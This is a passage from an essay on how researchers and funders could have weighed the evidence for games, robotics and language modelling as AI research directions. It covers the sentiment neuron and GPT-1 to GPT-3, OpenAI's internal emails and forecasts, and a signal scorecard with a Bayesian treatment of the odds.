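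The 96% success rate in the Mercedes-Benz pilot matches that of Google's grasping robots in 2018, but the job was harder. Google's arms could take any object in the bin, while the humanoid had to pick brackets in the order the production line needed and put each in the right container, on working lines in Hungary and Germany. A factory may still find 96% too low, because a robot that handled 500 parts in a shift would make about 20 mistakes.

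None of these results measures exactly how much pretraining contributes. A laboratory could find out by running the same transfer test as for games, comparing a pretrained network with one trained only on robot data.

### A dead end or a missing input?

Robotics was not a dead end, and Sutskever's forecast that it would soon be solved was wrong mainly about the date. But OpenAI's method was probably a dead end for building a general household robot on a 2020 budget. More compute and better simulators would have made the hand more reliable with the cube, but there was little sign that they would have enabled it to do laundry. The missing input was broad knowledge of objects and instructions, which came from work on text and images that a robotics team could hardly have funded on its own.

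Physical experience may still run short, because text and pictures contain little about how hard to grip a bracket. Levine and colleagues suggested in 2016 that robots could collect this data while doing useful work. Ten thousand robots working 2,000 hours a year would log 20 million hours, 25,000 times as many as the 2018 grasping project. But companies will buy that many robots only if the robots are already useful, so pretraining may also be what gets this data collection started.

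## Looking for abilities nobody trained: language modelling

In 2017, a laboratory could collect text cheaply, and in far larger quantities than the data any team of robots could gather. It was much less clear what a network could learn from that text. A language model is trained on one task, predicting what comes next, which few people wanted done for its own sake. The case for language modelling therefore depended on the model gaining abilities that nobody had trained it for.

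### Why prediction might teach more than word order

In a review, "the strap broke after two days, so I was very" could grammatically be followed by "pleased" or "disappointed", but a model that has kept track of the writer's opinion will predict the next word better. A model that can add will do better on "twelve plus nine equals". The idea that such abilities improve prediction was familiar well before 2017. In 1999 Matt Mahoney proposed text compression, which is mathematically equivalent to text prediction, as a test of AI, and in 2006 Marcus Hutter launched a prize for compressing part of Wikipedia.

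Such knowledge improves the loss very little, however. A model that ignores opinion and gives each of the two words a probability of 50% has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, on that word. A model that gives 90% to one word, and is right nine times in ten, has an average loss of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33. But if only one word in a hundred depends on the writer's opinion, the loss over the whole text falls by less than 0.004. Spelling and grammar affect nearly every word, so a small network will use its capacity on them first.

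Greg Brockman gave Y Combinator much the same explanation in November 2017. He said a model learns spelling and punctuation first, and learns meaning only if it has capacity left.

Researchers had reason to doubt that training a network on prediction would give it useful abilities. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) acknowledged that stand-in tasks such as prediction do not directly encourage a network to learn what a particular application needs. Systems trained on labelled examples of the application usually did better. Expectations for computer-written text were also modest. In 2018 one referee for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, saw no reasonable way to judge freely generated sentences except by their grammar.

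### More text and larger networks, 2007–2016

In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google built language models for translation from as many as two trillion words. The models only counted how often sequences of up to five words occurred, and the translation system used these counts to help choose the most fluent of several candidate sentences. Translation scores kept rising as the team added text, though ordinary web pages helped less than text closer to the test material. With enough data, a crude formula that the team called "Stupid Backoff" came close to the best method for handling unfamiliar sequences. A reader could have concluded that more text was useful and could make up for simple methods, but nothing suggested that a model with a five-word window would learn to do more than sound fluent.

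The next advance came from neural networks. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) set a standard test on which a counting model had a perplexity of 67.6. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) used recurrent networks, which read a text in order and keep a running summary of it. The best single model cut the record perplexity from 51.3 to 30.0 with a twentieth of the parameters.

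That was strong evidence that neural networks predicted text better than counting did. But it was weak evidence that they had learned anything else, partly because the benchmark's sentences were in random order, so a model could gain nothing from following a story or an argument across sentences.

Several of the researchers soon turned to other work. Rafal Jozefowicz moved from Google to OpenAI, where he helped produce the sentiment result and wrote the Dota bot that a bot trained with reinforcement learning later beat. Oriol Vinyals went on to lead DeepMind's StarCraft project. So not everyone who saw first-hand how fast language models were improving treated them as the obvious thing to work on.

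### The sentiment neuron, April 2017

Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, about 38 billion characters, written between 1996 and 2014. After one pass through the reviews, they stopped training it. They then ran the network on each sentence in a test and recorded the final values of its 4,096 units. In the only step that used labelled examples, they fitted a simple formula that used those values to classify sentences as positive or negative.

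On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the method was right 91.8% of the time. The previous record was 90.2%, held by a combination of 30 models. The method matched a well-known older network with 11 labelled examples. OpenAI reported that it needed 232 to match the previous record, whereas earlier systems had used 6,920.

The formula used surprisingly few of the units, so the researchers looked more closely and found one whose value rose and fell as the network read praise or complaint. This unit alone correctly classified 92.30% of reviews from the film site IMDB, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. The researchers could make the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by fixing the unit's value, although the unfavourable ones sometimes included praise.

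The other results were less impressive.

| Test | OpenAI's network | Stronger or earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| Film sentences, positive or negative | 91.8% | 90.2% |
| Film sentences, five grades of opinion | 52.9% | 53.6% |
| IMDB film reviews | 92.88% | 94.09% |
| Yelp reviews of businesses | 95.22% | 95.64% |
| Relatedness of two sentences (correlation with human ratings) | 0.792 | 0.868 |

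On the Yelp reviews, a simple system that counted short word sequences did better than the network. A ten-thousandfold increase in labelled examples improved the network's accuracy there by little more than one percentage point. The researchers suggested three causes: product reviews don't cover hospitality or location, the network relied mostly on the last few sentences, and the simple formula could extract only limited information.

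A later analysis, *Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that removing the sentiment unit barely affected classification and sometimes improved it. A hundred units chosen at random did better than the sentiment unit. These results undermine the idea that the network's knowledge of sentiment was stored in one unit. The main finding still holds, because a hundred random units could only work so well if that knowledge was spread throughout the network.

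A more serious limit was that the team had chosen training text to resemble the test text. By April 2017, a careful reader could have concluded that predicting text can teach a useful ability without labels, at least within one kind of writing. It was not yet known whether this would work more widely, and OpenAI proposed the right experiments to find out, with larger models and a broader range of text.

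### A better network and two ways to pretrain it, 2017–2018

In June 2017, Google researchers introduced the Transformer. A recurrent network stores what it has read in a running summary, whereas a Transformer's calculation for each word draws directly on the other words in the passage, weighted by how relevant they seem. Training can also process all the words of a passage at once, which suits GPUs. The Transformer beat the best English–German translation systems by more than two points on BLEU, a standard 100-point measure. Most readers would have seen a faster and better translation system, but someone who remembered that OpenAI had blamed its network's poor memory for weak results on long documents might also have seen a possible remedy.

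OpenAI combined the two ideas in GPT-1, published in June 2018. GPT-1 was a Transformer with 117 million parameters, trained to predict the text of about 7,000 books. OpenAI then fine-tuned it for each task by training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples. GPT-1 set records on 9 of 12 tasks, including answering questions about passages from school exams.

A year earlier, Radford and colleagues had called it "unrealistic" to expect a model trained on books, mostly romance and fantasy, to capture the exact sentiment of a review. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on such a collection, and it scored 91.3% on a version of the same film-review test. Fine-tuning supplied some of that ability, so the result does not clearly refute the earlier judgement, but it suggests that narrow text was less of a handicap than the team had thought. OpenAI also tested GPT-1 on several tasks without fine-tuning,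 and its scores rose steadily as pretraining went on. That was the paper's most informative result for someone looking for abilities nobody had trained.

Four months later Google published BERT. Google hid 15% of the words in a text and trained a Transformer to fill them in from the words on both sides. The larger version had 340 million parameters and set records on 11 tasks after fine-tuning. It raised the best average score on GLUE, a collection of language tests, by 7.7 points to 80.5.

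By the end of 2018 the evidence for pretraining on text was therefore strong, but it favoured Google's version, BERT. BERT was better than GPT at classifying text and answering questions, although it was poorly suited to writing. A funder who chose between them on benchmark results would have backed BERT and might have made the mistake of ending work on GPT.

### Broader text, 2019–2020

GPT-2 was the broader test that OpenAI had proposed. Radford, Wu and colleagues described it in February 2019 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform tasks demonstrated in its training text, because doing so would help it predict that text. Web pages contain, for instance, questions followed by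 answers and articles followed by summaries.

The team tested this without any fine-tuning. To get a summary, they simply added "TL;DR:" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") after an article. The results were mixed:

- On questions about a passage, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four comparison systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples.
- Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.
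- It answered about 4% of a set of factual questions correctly.
- It translated French into English badly, scoring 11.5 on BLEU. But the team had tried to remove all non-English pages, and only about 10 megabytes of French had slipped through.

GPT-2 also set records on seven of eight language-modelling tests without training on any of them. The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, the field's largest standard test, where its perplexity was 42, worse than the 30 a Google model had reached three years earlier. Google's model had trained on text from that benchmark, and GPT-2 could not use longer passages because the benchmark's sentences were shuffled. Someone who followed only this test would have thought GPT-2 was a step backwards.

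Dario Amodei was referring to this step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 when he recalled that models improved broadly only after training on varied web text. In Patel's *Dario Amodei*, he also describes giving the model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern. It was roughly doing linear regression (fitting a line to data), although it had never seen that exact problem.

Amodei was speaking about seven years later, and he dates GPT-1 to 2017, a year before its publication. GPT-2 was also about 13 times as large as GPT-1, so breadth was not the only change. But the smallest model in the GPT-2 paper was about the size of GPT-1 and still broke several records on tests it had not trained for, which supports his view that breadth mattered in itself.

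It was also easy to make the training data broad. Ilya Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that nobody had to decide what data to use for pretraining, because the answer was "everything". Teams that use reinforcement learning, by contrast, have to decide which environments to build.

GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters. Training took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, nearly five times as much as OpenAI Five and almost 4,000 times as much as GPT-1. When a prompt gave a few solved examples before a new problem, GPT-3 would often continue in the same way, without any change to its weights. It got every two-digit addition in the test right, 80% of three-digit additions and 9% of five-digit ones. The team searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found only 17, so memorization can explain little of this.

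The next-largest model after GPT-3, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only about half the time. Yet GPT-3 itself did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. An informed reader in 2020 could have been fairly confident that larger models would gain further abilities without special training, but would have had little idea which ones.

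### Did anyone predict it?

Lakatos gave credit only for results that a programme's supporters had forecast and its rivals had not, so by his standard the sentiment neuron earned none. But when OpenAI announced it, the company also said it believed that certain large networks trained to predict the next step would generally learn such features. In his Y Combinator interview that November, Brockman said that the sentiment effect disappeared in a slightly smaller model, and that he expected faster hardware to allow larger ones with "qualitatively different behaviors".

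Brockman's forecast was public and dated, and few specialists would have made it. Bob McGrew, who later led OpenAI's research, said in Y Combinator's *How To Build The AGI Future* (2025, transcribed by VoiceTube) that nobody thought GPT-1 would work. He presumably meant almost nobody, since Alec Radford spent years on it. The forecast was also so vague that almost any new behaviour would have fulfilled it.

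The GPT-2 paper was more specific. It gave a reason why abilities should appear and reported that performance without fine-tuning rose with model size, so readers had grounds to expect a larger model to do more, and GPT-3 did. The team had predicted the kind of ability and the direction of change, but there seems to be no record of anyone predicting that arithmetic would become reliable somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

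On that record, language modelling deserves modest credit as a progressive programme from 2019, and considerably more from mid-2020. As early as 2017, a funder could have asked for a better test, with researchers listing twenty tasks, setting the passing scores in advance, and predicting how many tasks a model ten times larger would pass without fine-tuning.

### The case against, then and now

One objection was that high scores on narrow tests did not show understanding. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao studied a test in which BERT had to pick the assumption that made an argument work. BERT scored 77%, three points below the average untrained person, largely by relying on words such as "not" that happened to appear more often with the right answer. When Niven and Kao balanced those words across the answers, its score fell to chance.

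Their criticism was correct and is still a good reason to distrust any single test. But it cannot explain the best results of 2026, because a proof checker rejects a false proof whatever stray words it contains.

Critics also pointed out that language models reasoned poorly, and McGrew largely agrees about the early ones. He told Sequoia Capital that pretraining gives a model an intuitive sense of an answer, but that multiplying two five-digit numbers requires working through steps, which even GPT-3 could not really do. Most published text gives people's conclusions without the thinking that led to them. Reinforcement learning later taught models to work through problems step by step, so the critics were right about a weakness of pretraining alone, but it was not permanent.

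Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the most fundamental objection in July 2020. They defined meaning as the link between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends, and argued that a system trained only on the words themselves cannot learn that link. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages by undersea cable, and a very clever octopus taps the line. It learns the patterns in their messages and begins to impersonate one of the two people. It handles small talk well, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus has no idea what the words refer to.

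Bender and Koller also tried GPT-2 on "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that any model trained purely on text would fail too. GPT-3 had already proved that forecast wrong in May, two months before the conference that published their paper.

The argument was therefore a poor guide to what language models would be able to do. Its claim about meaning is harder to test, because Bender and Koller can reply that a correct sum does not show that the model knows what a number is. The leading systems of 2026 also learn from images and from rewards for correct answers, so an argument about form alone no longer applies to them. A funder in 2020 could have accepted the philosophical claim and still backed language models, since the decision depended on what the models could do.

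### How OpenAI came to concentrate on language

In 2017, language was one of several bets at OpenAI. Sam Altman's retrospective for the company lists three foundational results from that year: the one-on-one Dota program, the sentiment neuron, and a method for reinforcement learning from human preferences. OpenAI wanted to scale up all three.

OpenAI took years to choose language, and the choice was unpopular with some of the staff. Longport's *Former OpenAI Chief Scientist*, a translated transcript of a December 2024 podcast, gives McGrew's account. OpenAI's early culture encouraged people to try many approaches. Work on Dota then convinced its leaders that they could solve problems by scaling up, and gave them the technical tools to do it. They later closed the games and robotics teams to concentrate on language and other generative models, which McGrew describes as a critical but painful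 decision. He had worked on robotics himself and had once expected robots to succeed by 2020.

In the Y Combinator interview, McGrew adds that after GPT-1 seemed to work, OpenAI brought in larger scale and more varied data, ideas from Dota and the robot hand. The closed projects therefore contributed to the one that replaced them.

Brockman similarly says on the podcast Cheeky Pint that OpenAI observed that scale works rather than setting out to prove it. They saw it first in Dota, where each doubling of the processors seemed to double performance. But he is describing the project's early weeks, and the Dota team later measured diminishing returns. The Dota results are also weak evidence about whether a model can learn general abilities from text. They were a reason to try a much larger language model, but the decision to continue with language had to rest on the GPT results.

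The dates fit that reading. OpenAI continued its robotics work for more than a year and a half after GPT-2. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that the people who first saw GPT-3, in early 2020, knew something "epochal" had happened, and that in January they began a project to teach it to write code. OpenAI ended its robotics work that October.

Brockman says OpenAI also needed a product to keep raising funds, and that selling access to GPT-3 felt "totally doomed". He believes the first paying customer was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. In 2018 a board member had told him that if AGI were near, AI should already be producing enormous economic value. Brockman thought the criticism fair at the time, but anyone who had used it as a test would have ruled out language models two years before GPT-3.

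OpenAI has since narrowed its focus again, giving up video generation to concentrate on text models, according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Brockman predicts that text models will lead to AGI, though he has a large stake in the outcome.

### Google and DeepMind

Google had the evidence as early as OpenAI did, and its own researchers had produced much of it. It also had an immediate use for the BERT approach, announcing in October 2019 that BERT had improved its search engine. In January 2020 Google researchers described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. They found that models with lower perplexity gave replies that people rated as more sensible and specific, which was a direct sign that better prediction meant better conversation. Google did not release Meena, saying it was still weighing the risks and benefits. It published PaLM, a general language model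 with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022.

DeepMind's papers show a different expectation. In 2017 its researchers trained agents to follow written instructions in a simulated 3D world and argued that an agent's understanding of language must be "grounded and embodied", meaning tied to perception and action. As late as 2021, David Silver, Richard Sutton and two colleagues argued in *Reward is Enough* that maximising reward could produce every ability associated with intelligence, including language.

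McGrew gives a more personal explanation in the Y Combinator interview. He says DeepMind's researchers carried out a plan set by its founder, Demis Hassabis, while Google Brain let its researchers choose their own work. He calls his picture of DeepMind a caricature, and he competed with both labs.

DeepMind changed course on language models about a year before its publications showed it. It announced its language model Gopher in December 2021, but according to the paper, it trained the model in November and December 2020, about six months after OpenAI published GPT-3.

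## Weighing the signals with only what was known at the time

Most people who have explained why OpenAI settled on language did so after language models had succeeded. Two biases make such accounts unreliable. Hindsight bias leads people who know an outcome to think it was easier to predict than it was, and to remember their own forecasts as more accurate than they were. Survivor bias comes from studying only the cases that lasted.

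Suppose 100 equally confident researchers divide evenly among ten approaches, and only one works. Interviewers later seek out the ten who chose it, and all ten can truthfully say they were sure from the start. A listener may conclude that early conviction predicts success, although the other 90 researchers were just as sure and were wrong.

The remedy is to rank evidence by when it was written down. A dated document from before the outcome is better evidence than a later recollection, even an honest one. A public forecast is better still, because its author can't decide afterwards whether to release it. Recollections are most useful when they include a detail that can be checked or when they admit doubt, since hindsight bias usually makes people remember being more certain than they were.

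The sentiment neuron, OpenAI's 2017 result on Amazon reviews, shows how much it matters to use only what was known at the time. In a 2025 retrospective, Sam Altman counted it among the company's three foundational results of 2017. But in January 2018, Greg Brockman sent Elon Musk a list, which OpenAI later published, of the field's main results over the previous five years. It included two major demonstrations, AlphaZero and the one-on-one Dota program, and eight other breakthroughs that practitioners admired, but neither the sentiment neuron nor the Transformer. Brockman was trying to keep Musk as a funder, so he had good reason to include any result he thought would impress him.

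### OpenAI's emails, 2016–2018

In the June 2017 update to Musk, Ilya Sutskever called self-play "a key path to AGI", because he thought competing agents could keep improving without limit. The only language work he described was an experiment in which agents invented their own language. He listed no language-modelling project, although the sentiment neuron had appeared two months earlier.

Other documents from the period support this. In July Sutskever predicted that researchers would find the algorithm for AGI by experimenting in "a competitive multiagent simulation". In an interview that month with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Amodei, then at OpenAI, described the laboratory's agenda as reinforcement learning across many environments, much like DeepMind's. Brockman's private notes from November, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left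 out* (2026), contain the hypothesis "after robot hand and 5v5, totally diff world" (5v5 is the full team game of Dota). In another update to Musk in December 2018, six months after GPT-1, Altman put language third, after Dota and robotics, and hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot in the coming year.

All of this evidence has gaps. Sutskever mentioned "a few more cool smaller projects" in June but said he would report on them when they had significant results. The July email ends in blacked-out passages, and another blacked-out passage directly follows the sentence about stories and dialogue in Altman's update. Court filings include messages that OpenAI left out of its selection, such as an update from 20 July 2017. Musk's lawyers had quoted snippets of Brockman's notes, and OpenAI replied with longer extracts that also had cuts.

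The missing heading in June is therefore weak evidence by itself. But four leading figures at OpenAI described its direction to different readers over 18 months, and none of them put language first in the surviving text. The best evidence to the contrary is Brockman's public forecast in November 2017 that larger language models would behave in qualitatively different ways.

The emails also show that Sutskever changed his mind about compute. In February 2016 he told Musk that AI lacked key ideas and that big clusters played "a less important role" than the people who produce such ideas. Sixteen months later he attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. The first email is evidence against the view that OpenAI was committed to scale from its founding.

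### The forecasts of July 2017

On 12 July 2017 Sutskever made four forecasts for the next three years. He also promised a complete solution to adversarial examples by the end of August. Adversarial examples are inputs, such as slightly altered photographs, that a network gets wrong but a person would get right.

| Forecast | At the deadline | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics "completely solved" | No. OpenAI's robot hand had solved a fully scrambled cube in two of ten attempts. | No. Humanoid robots sort parts in a factory pilot. |
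| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | No, unless one counts exhaustive computer searches that mathematicians had designed. | Yes. The Unique Games Conjecture is one example. |
| AIs consistently win programming competitions | No. | Broadly yes. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the main university contest's world finals, one more than the best human team. |
| Convincing chatbots, though none that passes the Turing test | Partly. Google had not released Meena, and GPT-3 was about six weeks old. No system had passed the test. | Yes, and some models have since passed versions of the test. |
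| Adversarial examples solved | No. | No complete defence exists. |

At most one of the four three-year forecasts had come true on time. Sutskever gave no probabilities. If "should" meant 80% and the forecasts were independent, the chance of at most one success would be 0.2⁴ + 4 × 0.8 × 0.2³, or about 2.7%. But all four relied on his expectation that hardware would become ten times faster each year, so one wrong assumption could have made them all fail. The record is therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence than the 2.7% figure suggests.

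Three of the four forecasts have since come true, which is impressive for 2017. Their success does little to support his plan at the time, because the theorems, contest results and chatbots all came from systems first trained to predict text. A funder could have believed all four forecasts and still put the money into multi-agent games.

The promise about adversarial examples looked doubtful even in July. That month, Amodei said the subject needed more work, both to Wiblin and in jefftk's *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). OpenAI's update of 20 July reported a new adversarial example that fooled a camera from every angle at once. In December 2018, Altman still only hoped for models that would never make a mistake on an image that a human wouldn't make.

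Short forecasts are more useful because they can be checked while the decision is still open. In a June 2017 email, Sutskever predicted that the one-on-one Dota program would take a month, and it took two. He also predicted that the robot hand would master at least one of three tricks within six months, but the first public success with the Rubik's cube took 28. By early 2018, anyone with the email could have seen that robotics was slipping further behind.

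### Counting papers

In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved to Tesla, sent Musk a chart of papers submitted to ICLR, the leading conference on deep learning. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Karpathy warned that the measure was imperfect because not every company cares about publishing. Within an hour Musk forwarded the chart to OpenAI's leaders and told them they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

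Brockman replied that OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write papers. He suggested dividing the number of accepted papers by the number of people submitting them, and expected OpenAI to lead the field on that ratio. Both he and the person he was answering were judging the laboratory by a proxy measure. A count of papers favors large laboratories, while Brockman's ratio favors a small, selective staff. A funder could not have used either measure to decide whether the next year's compute should go to games or language.

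Musk's better argument was about money. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at 0% "without a dramatic change in execution and resources", and said it needed billions of dollars a year. Three months later OpenAI announced a for-profit arm to raise that kind of money. His condition was at least partly met, so OpenAI's later success doesn't prove his forecast wrong.

### The bitter lesson and the seven factors

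Two general arguments for scale have become famous since then. In March 2019, the reinforcement learning pioneer Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years the most effective AI methods had been general ones that use growing computing power. In the recurring pattern he described, researchers build their own knowledge of a task into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a rival approach wins by applying far more computation to search and learning.

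His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game.

*A Better Lesson*, a reply to Sutton by the roboticist Brooks (2019), appeared within a week. One difficulty is that, by Sutton's own account, modern vision networks still build in convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". These are human ideas about images, such as that a cat is a cat wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton's examples are also all successes. Measuring how reliable the pattern is would require including general methods that used a great deal of computation and still failed.

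Sutton's essay was little help to a funder choosing among the three bets. It counts against systems that depend on hand-written knowledge, but the game agents, the robot hand and the language models were all learning systems that used a lot of compute. Sutton did not mention GPT-2, which had appeared a month earlier, and he still thinks language models are a poor foundation.

Amodei described the other argument in 2026 on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had written an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in which he argued that clever new methods matter much less than people think. As he remembers it, he listed seven things that do matter:

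1. the amount of compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality and breadth of the data
4. the length of training
5. an objective that can keep driving improvement as the system grows
6. normalisation, and
7. conditioning, which, like normalisation, helps keep the numbers in a large calculation stable.

The document's date is uncertain. Amodei says he wrote it in 2017, when GPT-1 had just come out, but OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. He may have seen an early version, or he may have the year wrong. He also says Sutton's essay followed "a couple years later", which fits 2017 better. If he wrote the document in mid-2018, it isn't evidence of what he could have argued at the end of 2017.

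The third factor matters most here because it most clearly separates text from games. The main evidence for the value of breadth came with GPT-2 in 2019. A list that already included breadth in 2017 would deserve credit, but Amodei recalled the list after he knew how important breadth had become. Only a dated copy could show whether hindsight had changed his account of it.

Notes by jefftk from July 2017 give some support for Amodei's interest in scale. According to the notes, he saw it as one possibility that AGI would need only extensions of existing methods and "a lot of scaling", but he did not mention language.

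In May 2018 Amodei and his colleague Hernandez estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every three and a half months (AI Impacts, *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, 2018). Their analysis, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, observed that more compute seemed to improve performance predictably within many fields. Their main example of a very large run came from Go. Karpathy had told Musk in January 2018 that compute might even be sufficient for AGI, and then recommended self-driving cars as a way to pay for it.

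These views favoured scale in general, and Amodei says his document "wasn't about the scaling of language models in particular". In 2023 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that he first noticed the pattern in speech recognition at Baidu, when he added layers, data and training time, and later saw it in Dota and robotics. Others took robotics as a counterexample, but he thought it was only short of data. He says GPT-1 convinced him about language, because one model needed only a little further training to do many different tasks. By his account, a result from language modelling settled the choice, rather than his general belief in scale.

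### A scorecard for the three bets

An appraiser who accepts that scale helps still has to ask which approach can use it. The scorecard below rates six signals as of the end of 2017 and mid-2019. A score of 0 means no good sign, 1 a partial or narrow one, and 2 a clear one. In the last row, a higher score means the next informative experiment was cheaper.

| Signal (end of 2017 → mid-2019) | Games | Robotics | Language |
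|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth gains | 1 → 2: the Dota program improves until it beats the champions | 1 → 1: one short curve for grasping | 1 → 2: a shallow power law, then steady gains with model size |
| Supply of data | 2 → 2: simulators | 0 → 1: simulation replaces some physical practice | 2 → 2: web text |
| An objective that keeps working | 2 → 2: self-play supplies equal opponents | 1 → 1: people design each reward | 1 → 2: better prediction goes on improving other tasks |
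| Transfer | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 2: from reviews to many kinds of text |
| Unplanned abilities | 1 → 1: new tactics, within one game | 0 → 1: a robot knocks a bottle over to lift it | 1 → 2: sentiment, then answering questions |
| Cheap next test | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
| Total | 6 → 7 | 3 → 5 | 8 → 11 |

The cube result came out in October 2019 and OpenAI's scaling laws in January 2020. Both are among the best evidence, but they appeared too late to count here.

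On the scorecard for the end of 2017, language modelling scores two points higher than games, entirely because of the cost row. Without that row, each scores six. OpenAI trained GPT-1 for a month on eight GPUs, about 1.3% of the 600 it had in July 2017. The next step in Dota was the full team game, for which Sutskever expected each experiment to be at least ten times larger. The scorecard therefore supports a small test of language modelling but gives little reason to stop work on games.

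Language models also had far more room to grow in compute. OpenAI's 2018 analysis listed the original Transformer among results that needed only modest compute, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, against about 79 for a production translation system. Its figures imply roughly 1,700 for AlphaGo Zero, whereas GPT-1 took about one. Carey warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (July 2018) that experiments growing at the recent rate would soon become unaffordable. That problem was more immediate for games than for language, where training compute could still grow more than a thousandfold before matching the largest Go runs.

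Anyone who fills in such a table today knows which column should win, and that knowledge affects the choice of rows as well as the scores. An appraiser in 2017 might well have added a row for beating the best human experts. Games would have scored 2 on it and language 0, which would have tied them at 8 in total. With the same row added in mid-2019, language still leads 11 to 9. The 2019 ranking is therefore more robust, though different weights could still reverse it.

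Even the stronger results from GPT-3, which appeared in May 2020, did not persuade everyone. Soon afterward, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern described "remarkably little interest from researchers". Amodei told Patel that he was also surprised by how far scaling continued to work. In 2020, he had thought that adding reinforcement learning might be a better use of resources than building much larger language models.

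### From signals to a probability

To turn signals into a probability, an appraiser needs a starting estimate, called the prior, and a likelihood ratio for each signal. The ratio is how many times more likely the signal would be if the approach were going to work than if it were not. The calculation uses odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

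Suppose the prior is 10%, so the odds are 1 to 9. Smooth gains have a likelihood ratio of 3, transfer 2 and unplanned abilities 1.5. Together they multiply the odds by 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9, so the odds become 1 to 1, or 50%.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei recalled giving the same odds in 2019. He said he "wasn't sure" about scaling then and thought it was about 50/50, though he considered it much likelier than others did. He did not define exactly what he thought had a 50% chance. Still, a successful forecaster's memory of doubt is more credible than a memory of certainty would be. The ratios in the example are illustrative, so their match with his estimate does not show how he reached it or that it was right.

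Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each signal adds new evidence. In mid-2019, much of the evidence for all three signals came from GPT-2, whose larger versions did better on tasks nobody had trained them for. This is one finding, whether it is described as a smooth gain, as transfer or as an unplanned ability. If all three signals reflect a single finding with a ratio of 3, the odds rise only to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

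Partial overlap gives an answer in between. The second ratio should measure how surprising the second signal is to someone who already knows the first, and the third should take both earlier signals into account. If that reduces the ratios for transfer and unplanned abilities to 1.3 and 1.1, the three ratios multiply to 4.29. The odds become 4.29 to 9, or a probability of about 32%.

Whether the difference between 25% and 50% matters depends on the stakes. A laboratory that stands to gain nine times what it could lose should back the approach either way. If the gain and loss are equal, counting one finding three times could make a poor bet look acceptable.

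An appraiser can check for double counting by noting the experiment, team and dataset behind each signal. Much of the evidence in the language column came from GPT-2. Google's BERT, which was trained on different text with a different task, was a second source of evidence for transfer. It provided weaker evidence of unplanned abilities, because Google had fine-tuned it for each test.

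## Checking the signals against past mistakes

Language modelling eventually showed every signal on the scorecard for the three bets, so the signals may look more predictive than they are. A signal can appear in nearly every success and still predict poorly if it is also common among failures.

An appraiser can make two kinds of mistake. In a false alarm, an approach looks promising but then stalls short of its goal. In a false dismissal, researchers or funders give up on an approach as hopeless, but it later works. The counts below are invented and assume that 10 of 100 approaches eventually work.

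| Illustrative signal | Present in the 10 that work | Present in the 90 that fail | Chance of success when present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores rise steadily early on | 9 | 45 | 9/54, or 17% |
| An ability appears that nobody trained | 5 | 3 | 5/8, or 63% |

Rising scores appeared in nine of the ten successes but also in half of the failures, so their likelihood ratio is only 1.8. A funder who backed every approach with rising scores would be wrong 45 times out of 54. Someone who studied only the successes would still choose this signal, because they wouldn't see how often it appears in failures. The untrained ability has a ratio of 15, but a funder who required it would reject five of the ten approaches that work.

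Nobody has counts like these for real paradigms, because abandoned approaches leave few records. Famous mistakes can at least show which signals were present when people judged wrongly, and experiments on language model design provide some real counts on a smaller scale.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. Each of its detectors responds to part of an image. The machine multiplies the detectors' outputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, and returns yes if the total passes a threshold. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that such machines cannot efficiently do some tasks that look simple, such as deciding whether a figure is connected (all in one piece).

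Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, sets out a short version of the proof. Suppose each detector sees only a small area, and take a long figure that is in two pieces. Changing its left end joins the pieces, and so does changing its right end, but changing both ends leaves two pieces again. Let *s* be the original figure's total, measured from the threshold, and let *a* and *b* be the amounts that the left and right changes add. Correct answers require

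*s* < 0, *s* + *a* > 0 and *s* + *b* > 0.

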